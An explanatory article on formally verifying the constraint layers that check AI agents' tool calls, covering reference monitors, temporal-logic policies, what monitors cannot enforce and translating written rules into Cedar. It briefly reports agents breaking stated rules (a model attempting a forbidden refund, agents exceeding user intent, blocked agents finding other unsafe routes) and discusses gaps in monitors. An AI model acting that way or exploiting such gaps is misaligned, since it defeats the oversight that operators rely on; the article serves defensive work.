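# Proving safety properties of AI constraint systems with formal verification

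## What a constraint layer is and what a proof about it says

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. It might read a database, send an email or issue a payment, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. Many agents can reach their tools only through a constraint layer, which compares each proposed action with a written policy and then allows or blocks it. The layer is ordinary software, so engineers can apply formal verification to it. They can use machine-checked mathematics to prove that a precise description of the layer meets a stated requirement in every case, which nobody can yet do for the general behaviour of a large language model.

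Demand for such layers comes largely from language models' vulnerability to prompt injection, which training has not removed. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in an email or a web page can redirect it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats this as a residual risk that no product fully removes. It advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

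### An agent that issues refunds

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post about Amazon's commercial constraint layer, uses the example of an online retailer whose customer-service agent can look up orders and pay refunds. Without controls, the agent could refund more than its limit or look up one customer's data while serving another.

Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool processes refunds, and the arguments are the customer's order and the amount, $300. The layer suspends the call before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the layer works out what state the system would be in after the call and checks that state against the policy. If the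 policy permits it, the tool runs and the layer records the new state. Otherwise, the layer discards the projected state and sends feedback to the agent, which can try something else.

Amazon writes these policies in Cedar, a small language for access rules. The product's documentation, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, gives a rule that permits a call to a refund tool when the user is John and the amount is less than 500. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides every rule that permits it.

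### The reference monitor

This design dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report, assumes that one of the legitimate users is malicious and can program. As a defence it proposes a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do.

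Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These requirements depend on each other. Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the period, confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever its own supervisor code ran on the user's behalf. That made the supervisor part of the security mechanism, and nobody could analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explained that the mechanism must be small so that it is "capable of being proved to be correct".

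A constraint layer is Anderson's reference monitor with a language model in place of the hostile programmer and tool calls in place of memory references. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) cite Anderson and similarly assume that an adversary can make their agent, which works in a computer's terminal, issue any command. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also places the monitor where the agent calls its tools, so the rules refer to tool calls and messages between agents instead of machine instructions. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement is now called complete mediation, the condition that every effect the agent can cause passes through the layer.

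### What there is to verify

"Verified" can describe four different objects in an agent system, and a proof about one of them does not carry over to the others.

- The policy, meaning the rules themselves. Could any combination of user, tool and arguments get a $600 refund past them?
- The enforcement code, meaning the program that reads the rules and decides. Does it block what the rules forbid, on every input?
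- A plan, which Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools. Would this particular sequence break a rule?
- The neural network. For every input within some range, does the output stay within some range? It is hard even to express "pays only deserved refunds" in those terms.

Three kinds of software do most of the proving. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof that somebody has written. A program verifier, such as Dafny, takes code and the conditions it must satisfy, and tries to prove that every run satisfies them.

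Cedar shows why it is useful to distinguish between policies, a model of the engine that applies them, and the engine's production code. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check policies by translating them into formulas, so that a solver can tell whether two sets of rules authorise exactly the same requests. For the engine, the team wrote a small, readable model in Lean and proved theorems about it, for example that a request is never allowed if any forbidding rule matches it. The engine that customers run is a separate, much longer Rust program, which the team compares with the Lean model on millions of random inputs. So the theorems cover the model, while the evidence that the production code agrees with it comes from testing. That's a reasonable engineering choice, but someone who hears that "Cedar is formally verified" could easily think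 the theorems cover the production code too.

### Traces, specifications and a $500 slip

A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and states in one run. For example, the agent looks up an order and proposes a $300 refund, the layer allows it, and the total refunded on that order rises to $300. A safety property states that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite part of a trace. For example, "No order ever receives more than $500 in refunds" is a safety property. If a second $300 refund goes through on the same order, no later step can undo the violation. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because at any point in a trace, the refund might still come later.

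A layer that blocks every tool call satisfies every safety property about what it lets through, so a proof of safety doesn't establish whether the agent can still do its job.

A specification is a mathematical statement of what must hold, and people check a policy, program, plan or network against it. It has to come from a source other than the thing being checked, as Amazon's refund example shows. The documentation gives the requirement in English as refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts less than 500, so Cedar refuses a refund of exactly $500. Whether this is an error depends on the specification. The rule satisfies "no refund above $500" but violates "John can make a refund exactly when it is at most $500", because it refuses that single amount. If somebody had written the specification by copying the rule, the proof would have succeeded without revealing that the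 rule differs from the English requirement.

A proof method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Soundness matters more, since an incomplete method only leaves some questions unanswered. No automatic method can be both sound and complete for programs in general. Cedar's designers avoid this limit by restricting what the language can express. It has no loops, for instance, and Disselkoen and colleagues describe its translation into solver formulas as sound, complete and decidable.

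The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to apply. Tether runs each command in a disposable sandbox and keeps the effects only if the policy allows them. Its trusted base excludes the language model but includes the operating system's kernel, the software that traces what the command does, the network proxy, the component that infers the command's meaning from the trace, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

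### Proofs, tests and learned filters

Dijkstra made the classic argument about the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible share of the cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism. Anderson similarly complained that when a team hired to break into a computer fails, all anyone learns is that the security of the system is unknown.

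The refund rule shows the same problem on a small scale. It gives the right answer in tests at $400and $600, and at nearly every other amount a tester might pick. A solver instead takes the rule and the requirement as two formulas, searches for a value on which they disagree, and returns 500.

A proof covers every case of a mathematical model, but the real system still needs testing, even though tests cover only a few cases. While writing the Lean model and its proofs, the Cedar team found four bugs, including one that could make the policy checker run forever and would have been hard to catch by testing. Random testing then found 21 more. Six of those came from tests of the parser, for which the team had no Lean model and so no theorem.

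A learned filter also sits between the model and its tools, but a second neural network makes the decisions. The filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide whether the user authorised each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for approval. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the filter blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The filter missed 17% of these cases and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as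 permission.

These numbers are a good reason to prefer the filter to a tired human clicking "approve", but they are not a proof. Each is a rate measured on an assembled collection of commands, and it puts no limit on what happens when an attacker searches for commands that the filter misses. However, the filter can judge things that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether "clean up old branches" covers deleting the ones on a shared server. A policy on refunds gives certainty about the amount but can't establish whether the kettle was really broken. The two approaches can be used together, and Claude Code applies fixed permission rules before the learned filter checks a call.

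### For every action the model could propose

Most proofs about constraint layers end in a statement of roughly this shape: for every action the model could propose, the layer lets through only actions that the policy permits, provided that certain listed assumptions hold. In symbols,

$$\forall\, a_1, a_2, \ldots \in A,\ \forall i:\quad \text{the layer emits effect } e_i \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_i, a_i, e_i)$$

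where $A$ is the set of tool calls that the interface can express, $s_i$ is the state before step $i$, and $P$ is the policy written as a condition that is either true or false. A blocked call produces no effect, so it satisfies the statement automatically.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a result of this kind for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. Their Dafny code declares the language model as a procedure with no body. The declaration specifies only the type of value the procedure returns, so the proof must work for every value of that type. Specialists call this "havoc".

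A proof about the constraint layer can be useful even though nobody has examined the neural network in the middle of the system, because the layer receives only one element of $A$ from the network at each step. The network's training, its prompt, any injected text and any goals of its own can change which element it outputs, but the output is always in $A$, and the proof covers every element of $A$. A more capable model may find a sequence of calls that no engineer had thought of, but the proof covers that sequence too, because it holds for every sequence. The proof therefore needs no theory of the model's goals or reasoning. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents with a core verified in Lean, also aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

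A proof about a constraint layer depends heavily on its assumptions. The main one is complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity." Another is that the policy contains the right rules.

A guarantee that ignores the model's intentions can only cover what is visible at the boundary. The refund agent can lie to a customer in the chat without any tool call breaking a rule, and Moon and Varshney explicitly leave truthfulness and deception out of scope. The guarantee's usefulness also depends on how much each tool can do. A refund tool takes a few arguments, and a policy can constrain each of them. But if a tool can run any command on a computer, nearly everything the agent might do with that computer falls under one permitted action, so the retailer learns very little from a proof that the agent used only permitted actions.

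Even with a narrow tool, it matters who fills in the arguments. AWS's post includes a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. In that post, a user's customer tier comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order date as an input to the tool call. The set $A$ therefore contains calls with false dates. A proof about this rule would establish that no refund gets through with a *stated* order date more than 90 days old. To extend that guarantee to the order's actual age, the layer or the refund tool would need to look up the date in the retailer's own records.

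## Which safety properties can be stated formally

Whether a safety requirement can be written as a condition that is true or false at each step depends on what someone would have to know to recognise a violation. If one tool call is enough, the condition is easy to write. If the earlier calls also matter, the requirement fits this form once the constraint layer keeps a record of them. The requirement doesn't fit if recognising a violation requires knowing about everything that comes after the call, other runs of the same system, or a fact that no trace contains, such as what the model believed.

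### Limits on a single action

The simplest requirements constrain one tool call at a time. The retailer's refund limit becomes

$$\forall i:\quad \text{refund}(a_i) \Rightarrow \text{amount}(a_i) \le 500$$

which means that at every step, if the call is a refund, its amount is at most 500.

Checking such a rule may require looking up records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that must send refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule allows a refund if the shop's records show the same payment method for that order, or if the method's name contains "gift_card". In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it even though its prompt contained the rule. The formal rule blocked the refund. For gift cards, however, the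 rule checks only the name, so the refund tool would have to check that the card already exists in the customer's account.

### Order between actions

Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic so that a formula can refer to other points in a trace. Three are enough here:

- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always"): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
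- $\mathbf{O}\,p$ ("once"): $p$ holds now or held at some earlier step.

An airline might require its agent to check a ticket's status before cancelling it. For every ticket $k$,

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{cancel}(k) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{checked}(k))$$

At every step, if the agent cancels ticket $k$, it must already have checked ticket $k$. Without the shared variable, the agent could cancel one ticket after checking a different one. Kamath and colleagues' rule for reading an order has the same form. The agent must already have looked up the customer, the lookup must have succeeded, and that customer must own the order. Without the last condition, anyone with an account could read everyone's orders.

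Order rules can also forbid an action after a given event. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, written $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{read} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{send})$. A monitor needs to store only whether a read has happened.

### Limits on totals

An agent can stay under a limit on single refunds and still pay out far too much in small amounts. A cap on the total for each order $o$ is

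$$\forall i, o:\quad \sum_{j \le i,\ \text{order}(a_j) = o} \text{paid}(e_j) \;\le\; 500$$

where $\text{paid}(e_j)$ is the amount that left the account at step $j$, which is zero for a blocked call. The layer keeps a counter for each order and refuses any refund that would push it over the cap. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a similar cap on an assistant's transfers to each recipient per day, with the date supplied by a trusted clock.

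The kind of counters a policy uses affects what anyone can prove about it in advance. Ray shows that if the counters only go up and the policy compares each with fixed numbers, under some further restrictions an algorithm can decide whether the policy could ever block anything. If a policy can use two counters that also go down and can test them for zero, no algorithm can decide this in general. A layer could still enforce such a policy one step at a time.

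### Flows of data

Copying defeats rules that name particular files. If an agent may not upload the customer list, it can copy the list into a report and upload the report. A rule about flows therefore gives each file $f$ a label $\sigma(f)$ and updates the label whenever data moves:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{upload}(f) \rightarrow \sigma(f) = \text{Public})$$

Sistla and colleagues give an example in which an agent runs the same upload command twice. Their monitor allows the first upload but blocks the second because the agent has copied sensitive data into the file in between. The formula is short because most of the specification is in the update rules, which must define, for instance, what label a file gets when a program reads three files and writes a fourth.

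### Liveness

The requirement that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer uses the operator $\mathbf{F}$:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{answer})$$

This is a liveness property, meaning that some continuation could still satisfy it, whatever has happened so far. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites earlier work showing that every property of single traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

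A proof that covers every possible model can establish that the constraint layer always returns a verdict, but not that the agent finishes its task, because one possible model proposes the same forbidden call forever. *MENTOR* (2026) presents a layer that blocks calls violating a written procedure and also gives the model advice on how to make progress. The advice may well help, but the model doesn't have to follow it.

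Properties are easier to check when a complete plan exists before anything runs. Dantas and colleagues state properties of plans in a version of temporal logic for finite traces, where "eventually" means "before the plan ends", so a checker can test them by examining the plan.

### Properties that compare runs

Suppose the retailer wants nothing that one customer sees to depend on another customer's records. This is a case of non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what an unprivileged user observes. One version of it is

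$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t_0 =_L t'_0 \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

where $T$ is the set of all runs the system can produce, and the two relations mean "looks the same to the unprivileged user". If two runs look the same to that user at the start, they must look the same throughout.

Inspecting a single run cannot show whether a program leaks a secret. In a simplified version of an example from Clarkson and Schneider, one program always prints 1 and another prints a secret bit. When the secret is 1, both programs produce the same run, but only the second one leaks. The requirement not to leak therefore applies to the whole set of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time across all runs is another example. Standard temporal logics refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) adds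 a way to quantify over several.

Some hyperproperties can still be proved. Two finite runs are enough to refute the formula above, so a verifier can model two copies of a program side by side and treat "the user can tell the copies apart" as an ordinary safety violation of the pair. This method works well for enforcement code but poorly for a whole agent if the proof treats the language model as a source of arbitrary outputs, because the two copies may then differ for reasons unrelated to a secret.

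### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if all it can do is observe a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. He derived three conditions:

- The policy must judge each run separately, because the monitor sees only one. Non-interference fails here.
- If a partial run violates the policy, every continuation must violate it too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad step through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
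- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to intervene at some particular point.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them, though. "Nobody waits longer than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but stopping the program can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

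Ray proves a version of this result for agents, in which the layer must decide before an irreversible tool call and must leave compliant runs untouched. Such a layer can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would also obstruct an agent that was about to confirm it. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but that in effect replaces the rule with "no payment takes effect until its confirmation is ready", which is a safety property.

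A policy can often be replaced with a stricter one, because a monitor that enforces the stricter policy also enforces any policy that follows from it. However, the monitor then blocks some harmless runs. For non-interference, the usual substitute is a rule about labels. Sistla and colleagues' monitor treats data as having moved between two files whenever a script reads one and then writes the other, even if the written bytes had nothing to do with the first file. The labels also have to cover the model's context, since an agent that has read a secret could leak one bit of it by choosing which of two public files to upload.

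Clarkson and Schneider mention a maximum response time in each run as an approximation of an average response time. A deadline counted in steps can substitute for liveness, but a monitor can only enforce the deadline by halting the run, which leaves the customer without an answer.

### Honesty, manipulation, advice and malicious code

A condition on actions and states has the same result in any two situations with the same trace, meaning the same sequence of actions and states. If only one of those situations violates a requirement, no such condition can capture that requirement.

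**Honesty.** Whether the refund agent is lying depends on what it believes, which its messages and the retailer's records may not show. If it writes, "The warehouse expects more kettles on Friday," it might have inferred this and believe it, or it might have made it up to end the conversation. Records can show that some statements are false, but this tests accuracy, and an honest agent can be wrong. A narrower rule is that the agent may announce a refund only when the payment system shows a completed one. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, suggest a stricter approach for cancelled tickets, in which the software shows a fixed summary instead of the model's own text.

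**Non-manipulation.** Whether a statement is manipulative, even a true one, depends on why the model chose it and how it affects the reader. "Only two left at this price" may be useful information for one customer, while the model may have chosen it for another because it inferred that the customer panics easily. A policy can restrict particular tactics rather than manipulation itself. If offers go through a tool, the layer can allow at most one counter-offer after a customer asks to cancel, and the final confirmation can use a fixed dialogue box. An agent could still manipulate people within those limits.

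**Harmless advice.** "Take two tablets every six hours" is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an unrecorded liver disease. The harm depends on the patient's body and on what the patient does next, and the trace contains neither. Mathematical definitions of harm exist, but applying one requires a model of the patient as well as of the tool calls. A checkable proxy is that every dose the agent orders is within the hospital's listed range for that drug and that the patient has no recorded allergy to it. Someone has to supply the dose ranges and allergy records. Hong and colleagues did not implement ten checkable medical rules because they lacked the expertise, for example in which dosage units suit which drugs.

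**Malicious code in a permitted file.** The layer can read every byte the agent writes, but whether a script is harmful can depend on where it runs. Deleting records older than 30 days is routine maintenance at one company and sabotage at another that needs to keep them. If the recorded state doesn't distinguish the two companies, no condition on the file can allow the script at one and block it at the other. Even when the owner has stated exactly what code must not do, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it violates that rule. A policy can instead limit where the agent may write code and what the code can reach when it runs, for example by denying it network access. Sistla and colleagues conclude that formal rules can't stop attacks that work purely through meaning without making the agent much less useful. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another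 need a check that reads the content.

A learned classifier can supply the missing judgement. Ray treats whether an email contains personal data as a yes-or-no input from outside the policy. One can then prove that no email is sent unless the classifier has cleared it. The classifier's error rate is a separate, statistical question.

### How many requirements are checkable in practice

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of tool-using agents, from papers that appeared between January 2022 and March 2026. Of these, 49 (61%) state no policy. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, but it is never instructed to put safety before the user's request. Another 19 (24%) give only a goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Only seven (9%) state rules that someone could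 check against a trace. Two of those seven have separate rules for each task, and the other five have general rules but concern agents that do a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. The remaining five of the 80 benchmarks gave too little information to classify.

The team then went through the requirements in three policies and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them: 42 of 51 for an airline's customer-service agent (τ²-Bench), 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant (MedAgentBench). Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, most often on a tool's arguments, and the other five needed rules about order or data flow. The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order in which the agent asks its questions, and terms such as "explicitly" that take common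 sense to apply.

The 74% applies only to requirements that someone had already written precisely, which few benchmarks have. It also includes a medical policy that language models generated, because MedAgentBench had none of its own. For the two policies that people wrote, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%. The team built checks for most of the enforceable requirements but did not formally verify them, so the 74% is the share of requirements that are candidates for formal proof.

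Hong and colleagues measured the effect on utility by running agents with and without the checks, keeping the full policy in the prompt for both conditions.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a checkable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
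| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Completion rose in every row, although the differences on τ²-Bench could easily be due to chance. Completion probably rose because a blocked call returns an error message that names the broken rule, so the agent can try again instead of finishing with a wrong result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also finds that small checks on tool arguments and database state can raise task success, because they stop errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and lead to a wrong result.

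These gains may not carry over to other settings. Some τ²-Bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, so blocking the call is part of doing the task correctly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models, and newer ones probably break fewer rules, which would leave less to gain. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on a related benchmark in which blocked agents found other unsafe routes and seldom finished a task both safely and correctly.

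### Deciding whether a requirement is a candidate for proof

A team with a written requirement can work through these steps before anyone opens a solver.

1. Write two short traces, one that breaks the requirement and one that keeps it. If they are identical in everything the layer records, the requirement isn't a candidate as it stands. Sometimes the team can add the missing fact, for instance by taking an order's date from the retailer's database.
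2. Check that the fact is available when the layer has to decide. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot that plans to visit a room where a clinical procedure turns out to be under way. No check of the plan against the instructions could reveal that, so the rule needs a later check against the current state of the building.
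3. Ask whether a single run can demonstrate a violation. If it takes two, use a stricter rule about labels or, for ordinary code, attempt a proof about two copies.
4. Ask whether every violation shows after finitely many steps and is then beyond repair. Requirements with "eventually" in them usually fail here, and the team has to choose a deadline or prove something about a complete plan.
5. Ask whether blocking a tool call would prevent the violation. If it wouldn't, the layer can at best report it.
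6. Underline every word that takes judgement, such as "private" or "necessary". Replace each with a condition that a program can evaluate, or name the classifier whose answer will count.
7. List what the new rule wrongly allows and what it wrongly blocks. τ²-Bench tells its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest a checkable version that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Under that rule, a customer who writes "I'd like my money back" gets nothing, and whoever owns the requirement has to decide whether that is acceptable.

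## Turning written rules into a formal specification

Once a team has a checkable requirement, someone must write it as a formula. Later tools rarely catch mistakes in this step, because a solver or proof assistant works only from the formula, not from what the company meant.

### One sentence of a refund policy

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, an Amazon paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes formalising Ryanair's refund policy. Under the policy, passengers may be able to get their money back when a flight's departure is delayed by five hours or more. Suppose an airline with this policy gives an agent a refund tool and wants the constraint layer to block refunds that the policy doesn't allow.

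The first step is to resolve ambiguity. As An and colleagues point out, the sentence doesn't specify whether someone who took the late flight anyway can claim. Elsewhere the policy explicitly makes not travelling a condition, so the omission here could be deliberate or an oversight. The team can't settle this by logic, but it can write down both readings until the airline decides.

The sentence also gives just one sufficient condition for a refund, but a constraint layer needs the full list of grounds to determine when a refund is not allowed. A formula written from this sentence alone would block refunds for cancelled flights.

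Next come the facts and where the layer can get them. The length of the delay is in the airline's operations records and boarding is in the gate records, so the model needs to supply only a booking reference $b$. There is a catch with timing. A passenger may give up and go home while the delay is still an estimate, so the team has to choose between the announced delay and the actual one. Say it picks the announced delay, $d(b)$, in minutes. Let $\text{flew}(b)$ mean that the passenger boarded, and let $\text{other}(b)$ mean that some other ground for a refund applies. The two readings are

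$$A:\quad \mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{refund}(b) \rightarrow d(b) \ge 300 \,\lor\, \text{other}(b)\big)$$

$$B:\quad \mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{refund}(b) \rightarrow (d(b) \ge 300 \land \neg\text{flew}(b)) \,\lor\, \text{other}(b)\big)$$

Finally, the team tries both formulas on cases.

| Case | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours late, passenger went home | allow | allow |
| 6 hours late, passenger flew | allow | block |
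| Exactly 5 hours late, passenger went home | allow | allow |
| 4 hours 59 minutes late, passenger went home | block | block |
| Flight cancelled | allow | allow |

A solver can find the second row automatically if the team uses it to search for values on which $A$ and $B$ disagree. The airline's refunds manager then only has to answer a question about a passenger, which is much easier than reviewing a formula.

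### Generator, checker and critic

Formalising a whole policy manual by hand is slow, so there is much interest in autoformalisation, the machine translation of written rules into formal logic or code. In a common design, a language model called the generator drafts the formal rules. Ordinary software, the checker, rejects drafts that break the grammar or mention facts that don't exist. Another language model, the critic, compares the draft's meaning with the original text. Any problems the checker or critic finds go back to the generator, and the loop repeats.

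Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) built such a loop for Cedar in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Its inputs are the agent's prompt and tool descriptions, and the company's policy documents. Code first turns the tool descriptions into a schema listing the actions and fields that a rule may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. The checker uses Cedar's own tools to look for syntax errors, schema mismatches, conflicts and rules with no effect, and allows up to three retries. The critic uses one call to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the draft against a rubric and a second call to verify that judgement.

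Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so separate code reads the trace and computes facts such as "the user has confirmed this write" for the Cedar rules to use. That code is part of the trusted base, and some of it is imprecise. For example, one rule blocks prescriptions until the user has confirmed an allergy check, and the code detects that confirmation by searching the user's messages for a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". A pattern like that could easily match "I haven't checked her allergies".

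Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on the medical-records policy that Hong and colleagues wrote for MedAgentBench. Mondl and colleagues count 88 rules in that policy, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had hand-coded. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their own rules cover substantially more, but they don't say how many of the 88. Their published rule set has 39 prohibitions. Nineteen cite the policy document and cover 17 of its numbered clauses. The other 20 cite Hong and colleagues' code, because Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed those checks separately to make the comparison fair. Clauses and rules are different units, so these counts don't show which set covers more.

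The main evidence is how often the Cedar rules would have blocked recorded runs. On ordinary tasks where Hong and colleagues' checks had already been active, the rules would have blocked 167 of 300 runs, including 85 of the 86 that tried to write to a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues attribute these blocks to parts of the policy that the hand-coded checks missed. But overly strict rules would produce the same numbers, and the experiment didn't measure whether agents could still finish their tasks, so its results don't show which explanation is right. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require the user to confirm a write, and in a replay an agent can't respond to a block by asking for that confirmation.

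Comments in the published code also reveal several places where the meaning shifted:

- "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at a time. The comments describe 50 as a heuristic.
- The policy tells the agent to confirm whether a repeated entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids every repeat, because the recorded runs contain no sign of such a confirmation.
- The policy allows urgent orders only if the user asked for urgency. An early rule blocked them even then, and the team replaced it. However, one of the transcribed rules blocks any order whose stated priority is *not* urgent. With both rules in force, an order marked "routine" can never go through.

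### How often a translation keeps its meaning

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for agent safety, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) obtained these figures in *Planetarium* by asking models to translate descriptions of simple planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for automated planners. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without extra training, and a version of Gemma 2 27B that the team had trained on the task got the best result, 34.2%.

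Planetarium checks the meaning of each translation unusually strictly. An algorithm turns the translation into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, and looks for a one-to-one match with the reference graph. Zuo and colleagues prove that a match exists exactly when the two files describe equivalent problems. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% were solvable, meaning that a planner could find a plan, but most of these described the wrong problem. Many failures came from models declaring types for objects, a common practice in PDDL, when the given domain didn't use them, rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

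These scores are now badly out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos et al., 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems per condition, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 kept the meaning in 93% of cases without a worked example in the prompt and 98% with one, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept it in 100% either way. Repair added little because both models already scored at least 93% on the first attempt.

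Accuracy is harder to judge on problems that involve time and quantities. The same two models produced files that passed all the automatic checks at least 93% of the time, but only 7% to 25% of the files matched the reference. A match requires the same encoding apart from the names of objects, so the comparison can reject correct translations. On Planetarium, all 60 of Opus 4.7's translations without an example had the right meaning, but only 46 matched. The true accuracy on problems with time and quantities is therefore unknown. *PDDLCoder* (2026) instead tests whether the resulting plans work, since a description can have several valid encodings.

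*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses several generators to translate text into temporal logic and compares the meanings of their formulas. Its evaluation removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. On real driving law, the main obstacle was that the formal language had no symbols for some of the facts the law referred to.

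### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that translates a chatbot's statements into logic, rather than an agent's actions. It first turns a policy document into variables and logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, language models produce three translations of the exchange into premises ("the customer is a senior") and claims ("the customer can't afford entry"). If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the claims follow from the premises and the rules.

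An and colleagues tested this three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, using unreviewed rules. The resulting 1,689 decisions give three quite different figures.

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% "soundness" | 1 − 10/1,689 | How rarely a request ends in a wrong approval |
| 94.4% precision | 169/179 | How often an approval is right |
| 14.9% recall | 169/1,131 | How many correct answers get approved |

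"Soundness" here is a measured rate, unlike the soundness of a proof method. A service that never approved anything would score 100% on it. An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved, and they acknowledge that it must be read alongside recall.

Amazon's marketing describes accuracy less carefully. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a reader could easily take to mean that the service recognises 99% of correct answers. In the AWS post *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) write that more than 99% of the answers flagged as valid were correct. That is a claim about precision, which is 94.4% in An and colleagues' table.

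Low recall may be acceptable in this product, since an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, cut the service's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut right approvals from 317 to 169. Some errors remain even when the translations agree, either because the models make the same translation error or because the rules themselves are wrong.

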